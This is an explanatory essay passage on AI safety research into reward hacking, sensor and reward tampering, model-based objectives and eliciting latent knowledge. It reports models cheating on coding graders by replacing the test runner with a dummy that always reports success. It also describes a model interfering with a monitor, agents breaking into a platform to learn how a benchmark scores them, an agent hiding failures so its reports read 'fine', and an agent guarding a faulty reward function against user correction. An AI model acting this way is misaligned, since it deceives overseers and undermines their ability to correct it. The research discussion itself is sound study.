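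Learning to cheat can make a model generally more attentive to its grader, though not always by much. It might also make the model behave worse in other ways. Earlier work at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned and, for instance, sabotaged other work. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost none of this when they trained the same two open models on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Unlike the Anthropic team, they did not first train the models on documents describing the exploits.

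The models learned to cheat reliably, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one environment, the test commands reported success through a numerical code, and both models learned to replace the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always returned the code for success. Like the AI that overwrote its timer, they falsified an input to the score. Both models also cheated more often than before in environments they had never seen.

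But on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, the trained models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as the original Kimi also did. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken and unsafe model. It cheated less for a while and then went back to cheating, with no wider effect on its behaviour.

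Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A model that strongly wanted reward should have looked for weaknesses wherever reward was available. In a maze environment, the trained models could have searched the computer's files for the reward function, but they mostly didn't. The few times they found it, they exploited it. In other new environments, they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that nearly all their training tasks involved software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive.

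Some agents have been much more persistent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents faced impossible tasks, and they apparently broke in more to learn how a benchmark scored them than to steal its answers. An agent with an impossible task cannot choose to complete it and forgo the reward, so the incident doesn't test Turner's prediction, which requires that choice.

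None of these results meets all three of Turner's conditions. The experiment with promises measures whose preferences a model follows, and the model did not interfere with the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did interfere with their scoring, but only in some environments, and nobody offered them a clear choice between reward and a finished task. These results refute neither prediction, but they make it harder to argue that trained models are indifferent to how they are scored.

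### A grader's verdict and an observation

A system that cares about its grader's verdict has something close to a perceptual objective, but the perceptions are the grader's. States that look the same to the grader get the same verdict, so a system that cares only about the verdict has no reason to prefer a real success to a perfect imitation, or to reveal a failure rather than hide it.

Wanting a favourable verdict differs from wanting an observation because the verdict is an event in the world, which the system may never perceive. Suppose the workshop arm has its own camera, separate from the one that feeds the counting program. An arm that wants to see many clips could achieve its goal by putting the photograph in front of its own camera. An arm that wants a high count from the program would have to put the photograph in front of the program's camera instead. A delusion box on this second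 arm's own input would be useless to it unless the box also changed what the grader received. The second arm's objective is environmental in form, although the only part of the environment it cares about is the grader's judgement.

The two kinds of system also behave differently when nobody is grading. A camera always delivers some image, even if it is black, so an arm that wants a certain image always has something to aim at. Without a grader, a reward-seeking model has no verdict to pursue, and Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers want. It might carry on as usual out of habit, imagine a grader and try to please it, or follow some other aim.

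The experiments so far have mainly changed what models believe about *U*, the grader's standards. A model that switches to list comprehensions because the grader likes them really does write list comprehensions, so the grader is not misled. Sensor tampering depends on *O*, what the grader can see. One could adapt the method by training one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader reads the full record of the model's work, and another on documents saying that the grader reads only the final report. If the second copy hid more of its failures, that would be more direct evidence that the model cares about how its work looks.

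## Scoring the system's model of the world instead of its observations

A designer who wants clips can have the workshop arm estimate how many clips exist, and score the arm on that estimate instead of on the image. The arm can only base its estimate on observations, but a good estimate also accounts for how each image was produced. An arm that has just put a photograph over its lens can infer that the next image will contain no information about the tray.

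A model-based objective depends on the system's own estimate of the world state. Hibbard proposed this kind of objective in 2012 as an answer to the delusion box, and he explains it using his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares how they are, and he judges this by his mental model of them, not by what he sees at that moment, so he would avoid a delusion that made the model inaccurate. A film on television also shows him things that aren't there, but he has no such reason to avoid it, because it changes only his model of a make-believe world.

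### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its history *h*, the full record of its actions and observations. The model is the program *q* that gives the most probable explanation of that record. In the second step, the agent scores the internal states *z* of the model, weighted by their probabilities:

*u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q) u(h, z)*

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses the bit's next value and scores 1 if the guess is right. The agent normally observes the bit, but it can replace the observation with a value it chooses, which makes a very simple delusion box.

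The agent can discover that the bit is separate from the observation. If it overrides the observation for a step or two after the bit has changed and then stops, the earlier value returns. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a hidden variable. The workshop arm could learn about its tray in the same way, by briefly covering the lens and then finding the forty clips still there.

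An agent that keeps observing the bit can predict it on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overrides the observation, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. If the score instead compared the guess with the observation, the agent could set each observation to match its guess and score 1 every time. Using the box is therefore the best plan under the perceptual objective but a bad one under the model-based objective.

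The agent still has no reason to observe the bit all the time. It only needs to look once every four steps, just after the bit may have changed, and overriding the other three observations does not lower its score. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe at all. He acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

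The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent must find the part of its model that fits this description. For a real agent, Hibbard suggests a goal such as John Smith being healthy, with text or pictures to identify him. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent has no usable objective and can only fail or keep searching.

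### The expected number of clips

In the workshop, the model-based score of a history is the expected number of clips:

*V(h) = E[clips | h] = Σₛ P(s|h) × clips(s)*

In state A, the arm has put 40 clips on the tray and 1,000 in the closed drawer, so its expected number of clips is 1,040. If it replaced the camera's feed with a synthetic one, the camera count would rise to 10,000, but the expected number would stay at 1,040, because the history would include the replacement. The synthetic image would be equally likely however many clips the workshop contained, so it wouldn't change the probabilities. If the arm instead melted the clips in the drawer, the camera count would stay at 40, but the expected number would fall to 40.

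The general reason is a standard rule of probability. Let *a* be an action and *o* the observation that follows it. Then

*Σₒ P(o|h, a) E[clips | h, a, o] = E[clips | h, a]*

The left side is the average estimate the arm will hold after the next observation. The right side is its estimate for the action before that observation. An action that changes only observations leaves the right side unchanged, so the arm can't expect to gain by it. It may well lose, because it works badly when it can't see the tray. If it would make 60 clips in the next hour with a working camera and 20 without one, replacing the feed would mean 40 fewer clips.

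This works only if the history includes the arm's actions. A program that estimated the number of clips from the latest image alone would be as easy to fool as the counting program. Hibbard's result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's because their agents' utility depends only on observations, while his agents' utility also depends on actions.

The arm's choice of plan also depends on which estimate it uses to rate its plans. Suppose it could replace the feed and then delete its record of having done so. Tomorrow it would believe in thousands of clips that don't exist. This plan rates very highly if the arm uses the estimate it will hold tomorrow, but gains nothing if the arm uses the number of clips it now expects to exist tomorrow. Hibbard's agents can't delete their history, but he proves a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. If such an agent changes itself only for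 a strict improvement, and its environment can't read or alter its program, it will not change its utility function, because it judges each change by the one it already has.

### Does every goal come down to observations?

One might object that a system that has access only to its observations can have only perceptual goals. The arm computes *E[clips | h]* from a record of what it did and saw, so it must give the same score to any two histories with the same record.

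The objection is right about the arm's evidence but wrong about its goal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by Vanessa Kosoy, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she may never see the result. Everything she knows about malaria came through her senses, but her goal is to save that person, and a forged letter of thanks would give her only the experience of having helped.

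The two kinds of goal also differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone secretly replaces the workshop's feed, and the arm stops work because it believes there are plenty of clips. Stopping is a mistake if the arm's goal is actual clips, but not if its goal is a high image count. With the first goal, the arm would have had reason to spend resources on a check that revealed the false feed.

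Kosoy expresses a similar difference through regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. The score for histories described earlier gives every policy the same expected total as the hidden reward it replaces, but not the same regret, because under that score the reference agent must calculate its reward as if it didn't know the true environment.

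### Causal diagrams and two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues ask more generally which designs give an agent no reason to tamper. They answer with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other events and conditions, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and represents what the agent knows when it decides. Two rules connect the arrows to the agent's incentives:

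- The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.
- If every path from that thing to a reward passes through a later decision of the agent's, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

When the designer scores the workshop arm on the number of clips in the image, the diagram has two paths from the arm's decision to the reward. One goes through the clips and then the image, and the other goes through the camera's cable and then the image. Because of the second path, the arm may have a reason to tamper with the cable. The path doesn't prove that it does, since an arrow means only that an effect is possible, but if the path were missing, we could rule the incentive out.

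Everitt and colleagues apply this to tampering with the reward function and then to tampering with its input. For the first, they use a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the reward function changes to match what the user wants. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on two special squares.

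| Agent | How it rates plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | By today's reward function, expecting later actions to follow whatever function is then in force | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | By today's reward function, as if it would govern all later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
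| Direct learning | By the user's true wishes, with the user's input as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third agents gain nothing by changing the reward function so that rocks and diamonds are rewarded in future, because they rate future states by their current function. But the second agent can foresee that a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks, so it protects the faulty one. The third agent ignores this effect and lets the user correct the function. Everitt and colleagues prefer neither agent in all cases, because the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

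The result for the third agent rests on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states regardless of which reward function is in force. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the second agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next.

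The last two agents can still have reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, but it might include interrogating the user. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how the user's input relates to the user's wishes, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

### Rewarding beliefs

To study tampering with the input, Everitt and colleagues let the agent see only four squares at a time and reward it for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

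In principle, the designer can prevent this by rewarding only a fixed sequence of actions that completes the task, such as one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this has little practical use, because the designer must already know the sequence.

The other solution, which comes from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what comes next. Fake diamonds then earn no reward as long as the agent's beliefs track the real ones. The agent in the grid has reason to track them because it can remove the fakes and see the real diamonds again.

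But the agent might then tamper with its beliefs, as in the plan to delete the record. Everitt and colleagues respond as they did for the reward function. They propose that the agent rate plans with its current predictive model and ignore the effect of later changes to that model. Such an agent has no reason to influence its future model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

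Two further conditions are harder to meet. Observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or the beliefs won't represent this. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would favour the opposite behaviour with the retrained model. Even with a stable model, an agent might find belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

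An agent can combine the two remedies by applying its current reward function to its current model's estimate of the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, such an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. The reward function may still reward the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues also leave the design of practical algorithms to later work.

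### Tests in small worlds

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. Whenever the agent receives a surprising reward, the method forecasts two short training runs, one that includes the new experience and one that doesn't. It scores the resulting policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

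In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Training on that reward would produce a policy that pushes rocks, but the agent's current estimates still rate rocks as bad, so the method rejects the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws.

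In the tomato garden with the bucket, one of the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues supplied the method with a model of the garden free of the bucket's delusion. The result shows that a learner with an accurate model can avoid the bucket, but not that it would learn such a model by itself. The agent also needs initial experience without exploits, which in the grid worlds came from copies with the exploit removed. If its estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

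*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested falsified reports directly in a small simulated world where people ask for water while an agent has its own task that it is rewarded for. The agent may take an action only if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1 on a separate measure of acceptability, or if no available action scores higher. Balogh defines harm by what happens to the person who asked, so failing to bring water by the deadline is a lapse regardless of what anyone reports.

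After training, Balogh added an action called "hide", which earned as much reward as the agent's fastest work, left the person waiting and made the report read "fine". An agent whose measure was learned from reports came to rate hiding as fully acceptable and hid at almost every step. Its real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, but its reported rate was 0.000. An agent whose measure used the person's state had a real rate of 0.012, the lowest possible in that world.

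Balogh helped the second agent considerably by giving it a model of the ordinary actions and, in this version, letting it still observe the person's true state. In another version, hiding made the person disappear from view. The agent still avoided hiding when someone was waiting, because under its definition of harm a request that vanished without relief was already a lapse. Balogh notes that the method would fail if the agent could fake the relief, for example by making it appear that the person had received water.

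Balogh also calculated how much false reporting it takes for the measure to permit lapses. A lapse has a true rating of 0.2, so if a fraction *f* of the training signal comes from reports that always give a rating of 1, the measure settles at 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f*. This reaches the threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375, so a measure based mostly on the person's state can still permit lapses.

### Goals that no experiment can check

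A goal about hidden states can also be impossible to learn. In Kosoy's example, two states have different rewards but no experiment can tell them apart, as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no difference to anything she could observe.

Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. States A and B of the workshop produce the same image but are different instrumental states, because opening the drawer would reveal a thousand clips in only one of them. This means a reward defined over instrumental states can count the clips in the drawer.

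The reward must also be consistent across mixtures of states. If a state is indistinguishable from an even chance of two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward of this kind, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began.

An experiment may ruin what it measures. In Kosoy's example, a paperclip maximiser pulls levers to move machinery in a closed box, which can shape scrap metal into paperclips. A few mice run about inside and cause damage, and the sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening. The agent can look inside by opening a shuttered window, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and spoils the metal's shape. It can open the shutter now and then to learn which levers work, but it has to leave it closed most of the time to make paperclips and keep them. An agent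 whose goal was to see paperclips would have little use for this box.

Kosoy also proves a limit on the regret of an agent that alternates between ordinary work and such experiments. The proof assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake and can see which state it is in, though it may not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but must weigh them to learn which metal is heavier.

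A drawback of defining states this way is that if a simulation responds to every action exactly as the real workshop would, the two are the same instrumental state and must get the same reward. An arm with such a goal would therefore be indifferent to being moved to the simulation, unlike one scored on *E[clips | h]*. Kosoy also allows rewards that depend on both the history and the current state, which could reflect the move if the arm remembered it.

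The agent's own destruction raises a similar problem. If its observations afterwards are the same whatever happens, every outcome has the same reward, so a bodyguard robot would have no incentive to make sure its sacrifice saved anyone.

### Errors that a planner can find

A model-based objective works well only if the model is accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but thinks inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

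A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for plans that the model rates highly, and a plan may rate highly because the model overestimates it. Suppose the arm compares 1,000 plans that would each produce 100 clips, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 132 clips.

Some errors in the model could bring back the original problem. When the arm shakes the tray, hidden clips come into view. A poor model might predict that shaking creates clips, and the arm would then shake the tray instead of bending wire. A model that didn't represent the camera's cable might likewise predict that an action that replaces the feed makes clips very quickly, and the arm would tamper with its camera in an attempt to make real clips.

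*RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to repair such errors, calls this model exploitation and describes it as the central weakness of reinforcement learning with learned models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it rates one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. A model therefore can't avoid being exploitable by treating only some unequal policies as equal and ranking the rest correctly.

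The proof doesn't show how large the reversals are or whether a planner will find them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a simulated two-link arm has to swing upright, and found only small differences. The paper suggests this may be because the planner has a short horizon and replans at every step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives a horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds. But a short horizon is a drawback if the goal takes a long time to reach.

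Other methods keep the planner where the model is reliable. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, lists three: combining several models, keeping imagined runs short and close to real data, and penalising uncertain plans. According to the paper, all three give up improvements beyond what the model has learned. *SAFER* instead has an expert label staged failures and retrains the model on the states the planner actually reaches.

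### When the model's concepts change

Even improving the model can make the system's goal unclear. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things in a model.

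A perceptual objective avoids the crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. The workshop's image count would be the same for a given image under any theory of steel. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, for which any signal the agent receives is only a proxy.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead, using a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the probability-weighted average of the values of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second function that maps old states to new ones, and adjusts both so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

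For example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The program matched the middle square of the new corridor about equally to the two inner squares of the old one.

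The translation would be less clear if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The fourth square of the new corridor would then have a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The original goal does not determine whether these values are right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Kosoy's rewards avoid the translation because they depend on observable consequences, which any model of the environment can predict. But a designer who starts with a goal, such as a number of clips, defined in one model still has to turn it into a reward of that kind, and Kosoy leaves open how to do this.

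*Natural Latents* (2025) examines when translation is possible. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's. The guarantee still holds when there are small errors in those conditions. De Blanc's agent has a harder problem, because it adopts the new model precisely when the old one has made wrong predictions.

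## Teaching a system which hidden state is meant

The objective *E[clips | h]* relies on a function, *clips(s)*, that counts the paperclips in each state of the arm's model. The designer has to supply this function, just as Hibbard had to write his agent's utility function before the agent had learned its model. But a learned model may consist of millions of unnamed numbers, and nobody can tell by looking which of them together represent paperclips. *The Pointers Problem*, an online post, traces several apparently different failures to this difficulty, which arises because what people value depends on hidden variables in their own models of the world. The obvious solution is to show the system labelled examples of paperclips and let it work out what they have in common.

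### A bridge and a video of a bridge

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares three ways of using examples to teach a system to build bridges.

In the simplest approach, the designer trains a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, to recognise successful bridge-building in camera images. The system then looks for actions that produce a positive result, which it can get by building a bridge or by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designer can add a negative example of a television in front of the camera, but would have to think of every such trick in advance. The system may also keep learning new tricks after the classifier has stopped changing.

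Demski calls the next approach model-utility learning. The system learns a model of the world only by trying to predict what will happen, and the classifier sorts states of this model instead of images. The classifier should then reject even a trick that nobody foresaw, because the trick doesn't involve a physical bridge. If the model changes, the designer can retrain the classifier on the same examples, which would also deal with de Blanc's ontological crisis.

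People supply the labels, and people are part of the world the system models. The positive examples are all bridges, but they are also all situations that people labelled as bridges when training this system. This second description fits the labels perfectly, whatever they are, so more examples can't rule it out. A bridge that nobody had labelled would separate the two descriptions, but as soon as someone labels it as a bridge, it fits both. Demski points out that one can't label the same example as both positive and negative.

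One reader of Demski's post imagined that if a system learned the category of things that cause a person to count them as examples, it might produce stimuli that manipulate the person's brain.

Demski's third approach therefore asks people to judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. The system could describe an imaginary world that contains a bridge but no people to label it, and ask whether someone has built a bridge there. A "yes" counts against the hypothesis about labels. This kind of review can rule out only the wrong hypotheses that somebody thinks to test. It also requires people to understand the descriptions, and Demski expects it to be very hard to explain a learned model's states in human terms. Answers about imaginary worlds are also labels, so the hypothesis "whatever people accept when they read a description" would fit them too.

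### How mistakes favour the wrong concept

So far the two hypotheses fit the labels equally well. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why the wrong one fits better once people make mistakes. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "whatever gets the button pressed" explains this label, but no fact about strawberries does. A concept from late in the causal chain can account for everything earlier in the chain, including errors like this slip that happen too late for a concept from early in the chain to account for.

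Suppose a person in the workshop labels 1,000 trays according to whether they hold at least forty clips, and gets ten wrong because some clips hide others. The true number of clips predicts 990 of the labels, while a good model of the person predicts all 1,000. A learner that prefers short explanations may still choose the true number, because a model of the person takes more bits to describe. But an explanation based on the true number also needs bits to record which labels are wrong, about 81 for 1,000 trays with an error rate of 1%, and about 8,100 for 100,000 trays. If the model of the person takes an extra 1,000 bits, the true number gives the shorter explanation for 1,000 trays, but the model of the person does for 100,000. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore favours the model of the person.

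Experiments would only give the AI evidence for the wrong concept, as with the sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera. If the AI puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and the person presses the button, the AI gets a positive label for the fake.

Arbital suggests several possible solutions. The AI could stay close to the examples, buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could ask about detailed hypothetical cases instead of trying real ones, much as in Demski's third approach. Or the designer could bar the AI's concept of a strawberry from using the part of its model that represents the person. The AI might get around this ban by finding properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of how the person would react to it. Arbital still suggests that machine learning might solve the problem, but cautions that the problem may not appear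 in early tests, because an AI that doesn't yet understand people has to learn about strawberries instead.

### The apricot and the reward button

Arbital also describes a test that a solution should pass. The algorithm needs a causal model of its environment and must be able to learn goals about any part of it, including its own raw input. It passes if it pursues only real objects even though it is able to fool its senses or make fake ones.

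In the version with the apricot on a plate, the designer has two strategies for building such an agent. The first is to try to identify the cause of the reward signal, so that the agent's goal refers to the apricot that makes a person press the button. The second is to try to teach the agent not to tamper by gradually giving it more actions, with each step adding an easier way to get the reward by faking the apricot. At first, an extra signal marks every fake. The designer then turns this signal off, keeps adding actions, and hopes the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general.

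Two conditions rule out easy solutions. The agent must get better at delivering apricots as its range of actions grows, so the designer can't simply stop its learning. It must also gain the ability to interfere with the extra signal, because otherwise it might just learn to pursue that signal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for Arbital, thinks that teaching an agent not to tamper is easier to try with existing tools, but he is more hopeful about teaching it to identify the cause. An agent taught not to tamper might learn to avoid only its own interference. If a stranger starts pressing the reward button at random, an agent whose goal is the apricot has a reason to ignore the false signals and keep working, but an agent that has only learned not to touch the button may not. Yudkowsky adds that, in the best case, an agent might learn to identify the cause as a way of avoiding tampering.

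### False rewards and second opinions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), ask when an agent can learn the true reward from a signal that may be false. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function, *C*, determines what the agent observes:

*observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)*

For example, suppose a household robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from this reward whether standing in the shower is wonderful or worthless. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be false too. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this situation. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half the largest possible worst-case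 regret.

The designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Even if at most *q* states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can't get trapped, an agent that maximises the observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, because it learns about each state's reward only while in that state. All its evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited.

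Reports from other states can correct this. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms, the bathroom and the kitchen, distorts the reports it receives there. In both rooms it hears that the bathroom is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. Both values must be true, because if either were false, both rooms would be distorting reports. If the robot had heard about each room only while standing in it, the same two numbers could mean that both reports are true, that both rooms are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

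More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives reports about that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. At most *q* states can be corrupt, so most of the reports must be right. A careful evaluation in the laboratory meets the first condition. In the workshop, a person could tell the arm, while its camera was working normally, that a photograph over the lens is worth nothing.

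The proof covers distortions that depend on where the agent receives a report. If the person misjudges a state, the agent receives the same mistake wherever it gets the report, so a majority vote won't reveal it. The agent in the model also knows which state it is in and which state each report describes, whereas a person evaluating a plan for the workshop may know only that the camera will show a full tray.

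An agent that can't check its observed rewards against another source can limit the damage from corrupt ones by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one corrupt square. An ordinary learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01. Agents that chose at random in this way also observed about 0.92, and their average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, though it varied a lot from run to run. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

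### The diamond in the vault

A person who doesn't know what a plan will really do might ask the system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), study this idea by imagining an AI that controls the devices in a building that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted images people would rate most highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

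To predict these false images correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and reports it.
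- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video, and reports that.

Both answer every training question correctly. They differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when people most need the answer. If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator fits their answers better, as the strawberry example suggests.

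ARC looks for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation where the method would produce the wrong reporter. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that a method would usually fail.

In one round, the builder proposes to penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it needs. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later tears. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will show the theft. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator.

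The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first makes sure the camera will always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it determines either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This answer is wrong if the robber then takes the diamond. If the shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty may favour it over answering honestly.

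The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by treating the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations a person might consider possible after watching the video, and answer as if that one were real.

None of the methods in the 2021 report survived the game. Christiano nevertheless gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

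### What feedback on answers cannot settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. An agent that knows enough about its environment will be truthful whenever it is honest. This suggests training honesty by rewarding true answers, but the evaluator can reward only answers it believes to be true.

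Their main results concern agents that find the best policy under every change of conditions the theorem considers:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator believes, including the false ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would believe. This applies to any training method that has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

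For example, an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A system trained on these labels earns the same reward whether it predicts faults or predicts the engineer's verdicts, but only predicting faults gives the right answer on programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce the right agent, but training could still succeed. The theorem gives no probability of failure, and real training methods are biased towards some solutions, such as simpler ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world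 with the same variables, so their negative result doesn't depend on the difficulty of translating between two models of the world, the part of the problem ARC concentrated on.

### Telling the system how good its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues try to teach the model about the evaluator's weakness. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

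In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned *s*, a measure of how easily the evaluator is swayed. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, a model that didn't know *s* would earn 1 on average whether it accepted or rejected wrong answers, so it would have no reason to stop agreeing with users. A model that knew *s* could learn to reject wrong answers whenever *s* was below 1.

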